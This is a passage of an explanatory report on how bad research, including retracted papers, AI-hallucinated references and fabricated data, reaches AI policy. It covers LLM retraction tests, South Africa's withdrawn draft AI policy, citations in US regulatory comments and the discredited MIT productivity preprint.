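A model without web access can learn that a paper was retracted only from its training data. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this on three models whose weights anyone can download (OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B). The test used 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, drawn from the retracted or questionable papers that had received the most attention on social media. All three models were trained on text from at least nine months later, so their training data had a good chance of including information about the retractions.

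He gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted. GPT OSS wrongly answered no for 82% of the papers, Gemma for 84% and DeepSeek for 88%. All three were wrong about the same 125 papers. They correctly identified the same 14 as retracted, though only about half a paper would be expected if their answers were unrelated. Their training data presumably overlapped, and a few scandals were famous enough for all three models to recognise.

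Even the correct answers often gave the wrong reasons. Gemma stated that *Nature* had retracted a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, but it attributed the retraction to problems with reproducibility and fabricated data. The notice cited the origin of the materials, the measurements and the way the authors had processed the data.

When the models wrongly answered no, they often explained that the text they were given did not mention a retraction. Thelwall takes this to mean that they had only scanned the abstract and had not used what they had learned. The 82% to 88% therefore measures how the models answered one prompt. A different prompt might have brought out more of what they had learned, although people who use these tools for a review rarely ask about retractions.

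Thelwall also tested three models on 34,070 unretracted papers from eight MDPI journals, and false alarms were rare. When the models read the full text, they wrongly claimed a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. Nearly 47,000 other answers were missing or in the wrong format. GPT OSS and Gemma made all 55 of the full-text errors. With only titles and abstracts, there were 28 false alarms in about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. One invented retraction notice for a mathematics paper cited duplicated equations, other articles and the journal's editor-in-chief.

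Retractions are rare, so even this low error rate can make most of a model's warnings wrong. If 12 papers in 10,000 are retracted, as in the literature from 2021, a model that recognises 18% of them will catch about two. At the 0.06% rate, it will also flag about six papers that have not been retracted, so three quarters of its warnings will be wrong. It would probably do worse with obscure retractions, since Thelwall chose the famous ones.

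The MDPI set accidentally included three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models recognised that these papers were retracted in eight out of nine answers. The models can evidently use this information when it is in the input, so it is much more practical for a review tool to look up each paper's status and pass it to the model than to rely on the model's memory.

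### Tools that search as they answer

Live search helps only if the tool checks for retractions. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging, as it reported in *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*. Elicit cited five of the retracted papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. The rate for ordinary questions must be much lower, because these questions were written from the retracted papers and so matched them most closely. Consensus then added better retraction data, and in August it cited only five.

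A tool can also find a good paper and misreport it. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) compared the statements in chatbots' medical answers with the pages the chatbots cited. Even with web search, GPT-4o's sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

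Deep research agents run many searches over several minutes and write a long report. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2025) audited several of them alongside AI search engines in *DeepTRACE*. Depending on the system, 40% to 80% of citations supported the statement they were attached to. On debatable questions, the deep research agents were less overconfident than the search engines but still gave very one-sided answers. Whether a proposed AI law would work is a question of this kind. The systems audited date from 2025 and their successors are stronger, so the percentages are probably out of date.

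An accurate citation does not make up for a bad source. Perplexity reported the prevalence of bixonimania exactly as its source gave it, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of citation accuracy.

### What one bad study does to an average

Many systematic reviews end with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The usual method gives more weight to more precise studies. Each study has an estimated effect y and a standard error SE, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate. Its weight w is the inverse of its variance:

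w = 1/SE²

pooled effect = Σ(w · y) / Σw

standard error of the pooled effect = 1/√Σw

Take three genuine trials of a treatment, measured in points on a symptom scale, and add an invented one:

| Trial | Effect | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D (invented) | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The three genuine trials give an estimate of 1.5/2.25, or 0.67 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to 1.97, so there may be no effect. Adding trial D gives 6.5/3.25, or 2 points, with an interval from 0.91 to 3.09. This one trial out of four triples the estimate and makes the treatment appear to work.

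Someone who invents an effect can also invent its precision. If D reported a standard error of 0.5, its weight would be 4, or 64% of the total, and the pooled effect would be 3.44.

A standard test for disagreement between studies would flag Trial D, whose result differs sharply from the others. Reviewers might then use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and so weights them more equally. In this example the interval widens to between −0.46 and 4.46, which removes the false certainty, but the estimate is still 2. A more careful fabricator would report an effect of about 1, which would agree with the genuine trials and make the result look more certain without triggering the test.

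The size of the review also matters. If it included 20 genuine trials like A, with an average effect of 0.67, adding D would raise the result only to 0.87.

Xu and colleagues measured how retracted trials affected real reviews in the VITALITY study, published in *The BMJ* in 2025. They started with 1,330 retracted clinical trials, found 847 systematic reviews that included at least one of them in a calculation, and recalculated about 4,000 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. In total, 20.5% changed in at least one of these ways, including 3.9% that changed in both. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. As in the example, the changes were larger when a meta-analysis had few studies. The researchers also traced distorted results into 157 clinical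 guidelines.

These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that included a retracted trial, and most do not. Removing any trial also widens the confidence interval, so some results would have lost significance even if the retracted trials had been sound. But the study could remove only trials that journals had retracted, so other bad trials presumably remained in the recalculated results.

### Checks that review tools can run

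People conducted most of the reviews in the VITALITY study, so it is also evidence of how often human reviewers rely on bad trials. Some reviewers could not have known, because the journal retracted the trial after they had finished. But people also forget to check for retractions, which software can do automatically. Looking up a DOI in Retraction Watch's database takes a fraction of a second, and a tool could repeat the search every week after a review comes out. This check reduced Consensus's count of retracted papers from 18 to five.

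The lookup would not have caught bixonimania, though, because the trial had no withdrawal notice from May 2024 to April 2026, and the *Cureus* paper went 16 months without a retraction.

A tool can also filter by source. Excluding preprints would have removed both bixonimania papers but not the *Cureus* article that repeated the claim. It would also remove much recent AI research, since many important results first appear as preprints and some never go through a journal. Labeling preprints clearly may be a better compromise, provided the label still appears in the final summary that a policy analyst reads.

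Another option is to have a model look for faults in each paper. Thelwall used the same three models to check the MDPI articles for clear errors in their methods. Gemma flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal. GPT OSS flagged between 58% in *Humanities* and 95% in *Sustainability*, and DeepSeek between 58% and 86%. Thelwall checked 30 of the articles by hand and found that some of the alleged errors were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two were plausible, and they were too complex for him to be sure. A warning on nearly every paper doesn't help anyone choose between them. Stronger models may be more selective, but a tool's developer would need to show this with the same kind of test on ordinary papers.

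Checking a paper's arithmetic is more limited but easier to defend. The bixonimania trial reports average ages of 32.5 and 31.8 years for its two groups of 50 people, with standard deviations of 7.2 and 6.8, and a p-value of 0.52 for the difference. Those figures give a p-value of about 0.62, and rounding cannot explain the gap. A program could find this error without understanding dermatology or recognizing a reference to *The Simpsons*. It would miss a forger who generated a full set of fake data and calculated the statistics from it. It could also flag an honest author's typing error, so a person would still have to check the paper.

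## South Africa's draft AI policy and its invented sources

Some of the sources listed in South Africa's draft national AI policy did not exist, unlike the bixonimania preprints, which anyone could open and see were absurd. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the draft for comment on 10 April 2026. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April, after journalists had checked its reference list. Other governments had already published documents with invented references, but South Africa appears to be the first to formally withdraw one because of them.

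### What the department proposed

In the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), the department planned seven new bodies:

- A National AI Commission would coordinate policy across government.
- An AI Ethics Board would deal with bias, privacy and fairness.
- An AI Regulatory Authority would audit AI systems and issue certificates.
- An ombudsperson would hear complaints from people affected by automated decisions.
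- An AI Insurance Superfund would compensate people harmed by AI when it is hard to establish who is liable.
- A National AI Safety Institute would write safety guidelines.
- A monitoring centre would use AI to track how efficiently the state delivers services.

The department also wanted stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, an idea it took partly from the EU's AI Act. The draft would not have bound companies directly, but the department intended it as the basis for regulations and possibly new laws. Most African governments have not gone that far. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance explains in *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa’s AI Policy Moment* that Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya have AI strategies, which set priorities, whereas a policy also allocates authority.

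### How News24 checked the references

The draft ends with a list of 67 references. Reporters went through them for News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) and named five journal articles that do not exist. Two of them are:

- "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa", by O. Babatunde and P. Mnguni, in the *AI Policy Journal*. News24 found no evidence that there is such a journal.
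- "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability", by A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh, in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal is real, but its managing editor said that it had not published the article and had never published anyone called Burman.

The managing editor of another journal also confirmed that it had not published the article attributed to it, and the editor-in-chief of a third said he could not find the one attributed to his. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, looked up three of the references and could not find them, and neither could an AI tool he then asked. The tool's answer adds little, since such tools often fail to find real works. The editors' replies are much better evidence because editors know what their journals have published.

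News24 concluded that at least six of the 67 references were false, but it named only five and could not establish the total. Six is 9% of the list, which understates the problem because 28 of the entries are comments that companies, public bodies and individuals had sent to the department. Only 16 entries name an academic journal, and the five that News24 named are nearly a third of those.

The list's formatting suggests how the false entries got there. Seven of the 16 journal articles have their titles in quotation marks and no link or DOI, and all five false ones are among these seven. The other nine have no quotation marks, and nearly all have a link or DOI. Somebody probably pasted in the seven as a batch, perhaps from a chatbot's answer. The formatting does not show that the other two of the seven are false, but they are the first ones to check.

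All five false articles are also about AI in South Africa or Africa, while the other nine are on general subjects such as deep learning. Adams argues that chatbots invent more sources on African topics because they were trained on less text about them. That is plausible, though five references from one document are too few to confirm it.

The department first told News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. But in a statement on 26 April, which the law firm Fasken reprinted in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, Malatsi called the failure "not a mere technical issue". He wrote that the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control.

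### Did the false sources carry any weight?

Neither the Babatunde article nor the Burman article supports anything in the text. None of the draft's 24 footnotes cites any of the five false works, which appear only in the list at the end. Twenty-two are in a section that defines artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning. The other two concern a planning method called the Futures Triangle and a quotation from the OECD. The department's plans for the seven new bodies have no footnotes.

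The policy's main direction also predated the draft. The department based it on a national framework from August 2024, 32 submissions about that framework, and consultations within government. Fasken's lawyers noted that the framework was still in place and expected the next draft to take much the same approach. If they are right, officials had already made the decisions that the false references were cited to support.

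The lawyers were making a forecast, though, and nobody outside government can test it until the department publishes the new draft. The foreword also describes expanded pillars and additional measures that go beyond the 2024 framework, so the framework cannot account for everything in the draft.

A false source can also influence a text when no footnote cites it. Nobody at the department can have read the Burman article, so it cannot have persuaded anyone. But a chatbot asked about AI law in South Africa may supply a claim and an invented source for it, and a drafter could have kept the claim in the text and put the source in the reference list.

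The draft makes some claims without sources. According to one passage, "it is often argued" that strict ethical rules slow innovation, but the draft does not identify who argues this. Another passage gives an unsourced projection that AI will contribute about 19.9 trillion US dollars to the global economy by 2030. News24 asked whether the department had used AI to write the body of the draft as well as the citations. The department's reply did not settle the question, and Malatsi's statement covered only the citations.

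The false sources probably had no effect on the main proposals, but this is a poor defence of the draft because the genuine sources seem to have had little effect either. The department called its process "evidence-based", yet it cited no evidence for its most unusual proposal, the AI Insurance Superfund. It modelled the superfund on the Road Accident Fund, which compensates victims of road accidents, but it cited no study of how well the existing fund works and did not estimate what an AI version would cost. Deleting the false entries would have corrected the reference list without supplying this missing evidence.

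### The redraft

The government announced on 5 June that Cabinet had approved the draft policy's withdrawal, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and the official notice followed on 12 June. By then the department had suspended at least two officials and appointed a panel of independent experts. The panel advises the minister, while a team in the department redrafts the policy.

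On 26 May, while the internal investigation was still under way, Malatsi and his officials briefed a parliamentary committee. The technology news site ITWeb reported that members were unhappy with the explanation. Malatsi later gave a fuller account of how the draft had got through. Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026), published in September by the news site iAfrica, takes its title from that account.

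The timetable has since slipped. In May the department aimed to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). By late October the plan was to put the draft before Cabinet by March 2027 and publish it for comment only after Cabinet had approved it, as van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

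In November the officials responsible for the redraft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief members on it, according to Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). Members were considering a dedicated AI Act. At the start of December the country still had no new draft.

### What the withdrawal cost

The public will therefore get its next chance to comment at least 11 months after the first. The references caused only part of the delay. The department had planned to finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, but that year ended ten days before it published the first draft.

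Adams thinks the delay is harmful because the government has to negotiate large investments with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft without agreed rules. This is a reasonable concern, but the draft would not have produced such rules in 2026, because the department still had to consider comments, revise the text, return to Cabinet and then write regulations. The delay probably means that any regulator will start work a year or so later than it would have.

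Despite the withdrawal, the Protection of Personal Information Act still applies to AI tools that handle personal data, and the 2024 framework remains as guidance. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* nevertheless described the country as having no AI governance framework.

Nobody seems to have measured the damage to trust. Fourie told News24 that doubts would spread from the references to the whole document. Adams thinks the draft lost some credibility, which depends on accurate evidence, but kept its legitimacy, which comes from a proper process and mandate. She and her colleagues took part in the consultations, so she has a stake in that process, but she is right that a false reference does not invalidate the views of the organisations that responded.

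She wanted the department to verify the sources, correct the text and republish it quickly. Other governments have corrected such documents without withdrawing them. Withdrawal was still defensible, because the department was asking the public to comment on a text when it could not explain how part of it had been written. Finding out would have taken weeks, but most of the delay comes from the decision to redraft the policy with a new panel.

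### Other official documents with false references

Four other cases came to light in 2025 or soon after:

| Document | What was false | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, May 2025 | Some studies did not exist, and others had the wrong authors or journals | Journalists; the Washington Post found "oaicite", a marker associated with ChatGPT, in some of the links | The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a revised version within hours |
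| Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | Academic references and quotations | Academics, whose concerns the Australian Financial Review reported in August | Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had caused errors, corrected the report and refunded part of its fee |
| Deloitte's 526-page health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, 2025 | Citations | The Independent, a news outlet, in November | Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report |
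| Two threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect | Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany, cited by Der Spiegel | ENISA admitted the errors |

In every case, including South Africa's, people outside the organisation found the problem after publication. Journalists or academics had a reason to read these documents closely, so the cases don't show how common false references are in official documents. There are estimates for the research literature, but there seem to be none for government documents.

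The Australian report is a more serious case than the South African draft in one respect, because a writer uses a quotation to back up a particular point, while an invented entry in a closing list may support nothing. A false quotation leaves the point without that support and misleads the reader about what somebody said.

Unlike officials, consultants are also paid a fee that a government can withhold or reclaim. This gives a firm like Deloitte a financial reason to check its references, though in Australia that incentive worked only after academics had checked them.

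### A missing source and a worthless one

South Africa's draft cited articles that do not exist. The Congressional Research Service made a different error in March 2025 when it almost certainly summarised a real document, the MIT preprint on AI and scientific discovery, whose data MIT later disavowed.

Anyone can catch the first kind of error by looking up each reference. The South African list has 39 entries, not counting the 28 submissions, and at five minutes each, one person could look them all up in a little over three hours. Looking up only the entries with neither a link nor a footnote would have been faster. There are 14 of these, and they include all five false articles.

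Anyone who looked up the MIT preprint in March 2025 would have found that the paper existed and carried no warning. The same is true of most paper mill products that journals have not retracted. To catch such a paper, an analyst has to check whether the study took place, which may require the raw data or a specialist's judgement.

A worthless paper is also more likely to change a policy than a hallucinated reference, because it contains findings that an official can act on. An analyst who reads a bad study carefully and reports it accurately still passes on its numbers. Invented references, the error that embarrassed South Africa, are therefore easier to prevent and probably less harmful.

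Looking up a paper to confirm that it exists also does not show whether it supports the claim. In the South African draft, a sentence about machine learning extracting valuable insights from large datasets cites a working paper by Daron Acemoglu and a co-author on how automation affects jobs and wages. Its authors are eminent, but it is an odd source for that sentence. For the general definition of supervised learning, the draft cites a study on classifying heart ultrasound images. These mismatches matter little because the claims are uncontroversial. A similar mismatch in a footnote on the cost of an insurance fund would be a serious fault, and only someone who opened the paper would notice it.

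### Rules that governments have adopted

South Africa's department told MPs in May that it was enforcing an internal policy on how staff use AI, according to ITWeb. It is unclear whether the policy requires anyone to look up references. The expert panel is meant to ensure that the new draft is credible, evidence-based and sound in substance. Its review could catch weak evidence as well as missing sources, if the members have time to read what the drafters cite.

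In Canada, after the Newfoundland and Labrador report, government tender documents began to require bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI. The government also reserved the right to assess AI-related risks before or after awarding a contract. Officials can use the disclosures to decide where to look, but a firm could declare that it uses a chatbot and still deliver invented references unless somebody checks them.

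None of the governments in these cases appears to have issued a rule requiring a named person to open every cited work before a document is published. Adams comes close to proposing one, with requirements to verify sources, disclose AI use and hold somebody accountable for the result. Automatic checks are a poor substitute for now because they wrongly flag many real references in research papers. Official documents may be harder still to check, since they cite laws, consultation responses and reports that research catalogues often don't cover.

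Sources would be much easier to check by hand if drafters had to attach each one to the sentence it supports and departments had to publish the consultation responses they cite. In the South African list, 52 of the 67 entries have no footnote, so a reader who opened all of them would still not know what most were meant to support.

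## Evidence submitted on forty US proposals about AI

South Africa's officials chose the sources for their draft policy, but in the United States outsiders supply many of the sources that officials see. To make a rule, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also publish requests for information, which often ask for comments before there is a proposal. Most comments go on a public website with their footnotes and links, so they are a good record of the research that people submit to regulators.

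*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on 40 proposals and requests about AI to find out who cites research and what kind they cite. It does not test whether the cited papers were sound, so its figures can show how a bad paper might reach a regulator, but not how many have.

### 2,664 comments and 26,540 citations

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "large language model" and "frontier model". From the 208 results, they kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the file on an individual proposal or request. They kept only dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

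The forty dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. They also dropped copies from letter-writing campaigns, appended reports and unreadable files, which left 2,664 comments. In the main regression, these come from only 26 dockets, presumably because the other 14 had no comments left after filtering.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then extracted the citations. When the researchers compared its output with 101 documents they had marked by hand, about 80% of the links and references it extracted were correct, and it found just over 80% of those it should have. Errors of this size matter little when comparing groups, unless the model does worse on some groups' comments than on others'.

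The researchers used simple rules to sort most of the citations by type. For example, a citation with a web address ending in .gov counted as a government document. Claude Opus 5 looked up the rest online, and the researchers kept only the answers it was confident about. They checked 623 of these and found three mistakes.

| Type of source | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, including news | 14,403 | 54% |
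| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government documents | 5,095 | 19% |
| Laws and other legal sources | 1,678 | 6% |

Nobody has sorted 9,716 of the website citations any further. They could be company blog posts, campaign pages or serious technical reports, and AI companies publish many of their safety tests only on their own sites.

The method also tends to miss references to papers that do not exist, because it confirms a research article by its identifier or by finding it in a catalogue. Claude Opus 5 could not confidently place 1,359 citations, of which 752 were explanatory notes. Any references to nonexistent papers would probably be among the other 607, along with obscure but genuine works. Checking those 607 by hand would take one person about a week and give the first estimate of how many invented sources reach US regulators.

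### Who cites research

Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a regression to compare commenters at equal comment length. The two middle columns of the table give each group's rate relative to businesses.

| Commenters | All citations | Research articles | Cited research that came from their own organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 15.6% |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | no figure |
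| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.6% |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 15.6% |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 13.7% |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 40.3% |

The estimate for universities has a 95% confidence interval from 4.56 to 14.60, and the estimate for government bodies is even less certain, but both groups clearly cite more research than businesses do. Trade associations do not differ reliably from businesses in how much research they cite, though they cite over three times as many legal sources.

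Tran and colleagues examined whether companies use comments for information capture, gaining influence over regulators by supplying them with more technical material than anyone else can. They found little sign of it in the comments alone, but the data do not cover companies' other channels, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

Tran and colleagues classed companies as advocates for a position, and civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options. Citation counts alone can't support these labels, because a group can cite many papers that all support the same position. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record what any comment argued for.

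Universities and civil society organisations supplied 2,448 of the 3,812 research citations from organisations (64%), so most flawed papers would probably reach regulators through them, usually in good faith.

Self-citation is a separate risk because an organisation is unlikely to doubt its own work. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters whose citations the researchers could trace made 55% of all self-citations, counting websites as well as papers. The 38 include civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations. When companies cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the company figure is based on only 117 citations.

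### Two in five cited papers were preprints

Of the 4,451 research citations whose status the researchers could establish, 1,867 (41.9%) were to papers that had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted. The study's abstract calls the citations "nearly evenly split", which overstates the unreviewed share. That share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society, but the differences between groups disappeared once the researchers allowed for variation between individual organisations. Tran and colleagues do not treat peer review as a measure of quality, and these figures do not show how good the cited research was. The 1,867 citations were to 921 different preprints, 401 of which later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

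They note that their figure of 41.9% is close to one from Suh and Byrne, who reported that preprint citation in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The match is probably a coincidence. A closely related study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025), found that 2,363 of 6,252 American academic papers containing the words "AI" and "policy" (38%) cited at least one arXiv preprint. If Suh and Byrne counted in the same way, their 40% is a share of academic papers, while the 41.9% is a share of the citations in public comments.

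arXiv has meanwhile become stricter. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Chatbots had made such papers easy to produce, and moderators were receiving hundreds of reviews a month. Officials who are new to a subject are likely to start with exactly these papers, so the rule should help them. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped accepting a university email address as sufficient grounds for a new author to submit. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear evidence of unchecked chatbot output in a paper, such as hallucinated references.

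These rules delay much of the serious argument about AI policy, which appears in position papers that now have to wait for a reviewer. They also do nothing to stop a research paper with normal prose, real references and worthless data.

### Four steps from a bad paper to a bad rule

People who worry about all this usually have an argument like the following in mind, though they seldom spell it out:

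1. Part of the research literature is contaminated.
2. Policy documents draw on that part.
3. The officials who use it cannot tell.
4. The resulting error changes a decision.

Degraded research degrades policy only if all four steps hold. There is no serious doubt about the first, since publishers have retracted thousands of spun papers and hallucinated references have spread into the main collections of biomedical, scientific and legal papers. The evidence for the other three steps comes mostly from medicine and gets weaker with each step.

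### Retracted research in policy documents

Retracted papers offer the easiest way to study whether policy draws on bad research, because somebody has already identified them. Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023), in *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature*, used three databases to find policy documents that cite retracted papers, and interviewed some of the people who wrote the documents. They found that policy documents cited 2.3% of retracted papers. This is similar to some estimates for ordinary papers, so being bad enough to retract did not noticeably keep a paper out of policy. Some of the citations were innocent, because officials cited the papers before they were retracted.

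Favourable citations of retracted papers were twice as common as critical ones, and many came after the retraction. Papers retracted for errors were more likely to appear in policy documents than those retracted for other reasons. This is worse than the reverse, because errors are more likely than plagiarism to mislead an official.

The retracted papers that Malkov and colleagues studied were not specifically about AI, and nobody seems to have repeated the search for AI policy alone. The closest evidence is the docket study, which shows that a lot of research reaches AI regulators.

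It can also reach them indirectly. In 13 of 17 policy areas, when government bodies cited policy documents that use science, they cited those from think tanks most often, according to *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026). An official who cites a think tank's report may never see the study behind it, or a retraction notice on that study. Checking the official's reference list for retracted papers would miss the problem, because the list contains only the report.

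### Whether officials could have known

Retracted papers normally carry a notice, but people who write medical guidelines do not always check for one. *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines* (Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer) compared the references of 20,553 guidelines with a list of 63,047 retracted publications. It found 204 references to papers retracted up to five years earlier and another 126 to papers retracted more than five years earlier.

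The researchers then read a sample of 42 cases where a guideline seemed to cite a paper after its retraction. They could find no retraction notice in four cases, so the databases were probably wrong about those. None of the guidelines mentioned a retraction. Two cited the paper critically, but most used it as background or to support a recommendation.

The sample is small, but it consists of documents in which specialists advise doctors on treatment. Medicine has better procedures for checking evidence than AI policy has, so officials working on AI are unlikely to do much better. However, Malkov and colleagues found that some types of policy organisation were better than others at spotting bad research, so carelessness is not inevitable.

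For these papers, it is more accurate to say that officials did not check than that they could not tell. Checking is easy because software can look up a retraction. But as Oppenlaender points out, policymakers and search tools can respond only if the publisher labels the paper clearly. If a bad paper has no notice, officials cannot identify it without doing a specialist's work.

### Does the error change a decision?

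The best evidence that bad research alters conclusions is still the VITALITY study, in which Xu and colleagues recalculated reviews without their retracted trials. They traced 68 reviews whose conclusions changed substantially to 157 guidelines that had used them. A substantial change meant that a result reversed direction and either stayed statistically significant or changed in significance too. The study doesn't show that these reviews changed any recommendations, because a guideline panel weighs several reviews along with costs and experience, and might have made the same recommendation without the distorted one.

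Many people believe that an error in an economics paper influenced governments. In "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth falls sharply in countries with high public debt. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that politicians used the paper to justify spending cuts after the financial crisis, and that an attempt to repeat the analysis revealed missing data and calculation errors. Once these were corrected, there was no common trend across countries.

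They also mention the argument that the paper helped to justify a European treaty limiting public debt to 60% of national income. But the EU had adopted that limit in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, eighteen years before the paper came out. Governments that already wanted to cut spending found the paper useful, and it is hard to say what they would have done without it.

US research on how policymakers use evidence raises the same difficulty. Tran and colleagues cite work by Furnas and others, which found that only 5% of the papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both the Democratic and Republican sides. If each side picks studies to suit its position, removing one bad study may just lead it to cite another. Tran and colleagues also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments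 came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, however, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Some studies have also found that agencies change rules in response to comments, particularly those from businesses. Tran and colleagues could not test this for AI because many of the dockets they studied have not led to any regulation.

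A contaminated source could plausibly change an AI rule, but nobody seems to have documented a case. This may be partly because there are still few AI rules, and partly because such an effect is hard to prove. Bad papers can also do harm without changing a decision, for example by taking up officials' time or giving opponents a reason to dismiss a sound proposal.

### An estimate for 100 working papers

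Suppose an analyst preparing a policy on AI and employment reads 100 recent papers on SSRN, the archive for social science and law, and each has 40 references. Using the rate for August 2025 from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the number of references to nonexistent works in them would be:

100 × 40 × 0.0191 ≈ 76

At the Problematic Paper Screener's early 2025 rate of 1 in 7,200, the number of papers among the 100 that it would flag as spun is:

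100 / 7,200 ≈ 0.014

So the analyst would find about 76 hallucinated references, but would have only about a 1.4% chance of finding even one detected spun paper. If such papers were equally common in the docket study, its 5,364 research citations would include only about one.

Several assumptions affect these numbers:

- All 100 papers date from about August 2025. Papers from before 2023 would have almost no hallucinated references, and later ones may have more.
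- The analyst picks papers at random. Real analysts prefer well-known authors and papers that colleagues recommend, which probably lowers the number.
- Each paper has 40 references. If the average is 60, the 76 becomes 115.
- The screener finds spun social science papers as easily as others. It almost certainly does not, because few of its search phrases come from those fields, so the 1.4% is too low for spun papers in general.

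The 76 false references would be spread unevenly across the 100 papers. If every reference had the same 1.91% chance of being false, independently of the rest, about 54 of the papers would contain at least one. But on SSRN the share of papers with mostly unmatched references had risen by about two percentage points. Two such papers in the 100 would have at least 20 false references each, which together is more than half of the 76. An analyst who checked a handful of references in every paper would quickly notice those two.

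Also, these false references are in the papers the analyst reads, and the analyst's own list could still consist entirely of real works. They do harm only if the policy repeats a claim that one of them was cited to support. Most references support background statements that are true anyway, so only a small fraction of the 76 would matter, but nobody has measured that fraction.

The same calculation is not possible for the most damaging type of paper, one that reports convincing results from data that do not exist, because there is no reliable rate to multiply by.

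### The preprint that no text search would catch

The MIT preprint on AI and scientific discovery appeared in November 2024 and described the introduction of an AI tool at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. Teams using the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The most productive tenth of scientists supposedly gained 81%.

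The preprint became influential within weeks. Dugan and Lahart recall in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the preprint's author was photographed for The Wall Street Journal in December between two of his mentors, one of them the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, and that the paper was "cited in Congress". By May 2025 MIT had asked arXiv to withdraw the preprint and had contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where the author had submitted it.

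The paper's content, not its wording, looked wrong afterwards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, pointed to suspiciously clean data and thin materials science. Economists might not notice the second problem, and materials scientists had little reason to read an economics paper.

This case clearly meets the first three of the four steps, because official bodies used the paper before anyone had publicly warned about its data. The fourth is unproven here too, since no law or regulation is known to have depended on the paper.

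A young field is vulnerable because a single paper can make up much of the evidence on a question. The preprint almost certainly supplied a third of the evidence in the Congressional Research Service's briefing. Questions about AI's economic effects often have only a few good studies, and the newest tend to be preprints. In medicine, Xu and colleagues found that the odds of a meta-analysis's result changing direction when its retracted trials were removed were about 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with 20 or more.

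### Whether to wait for better evidence

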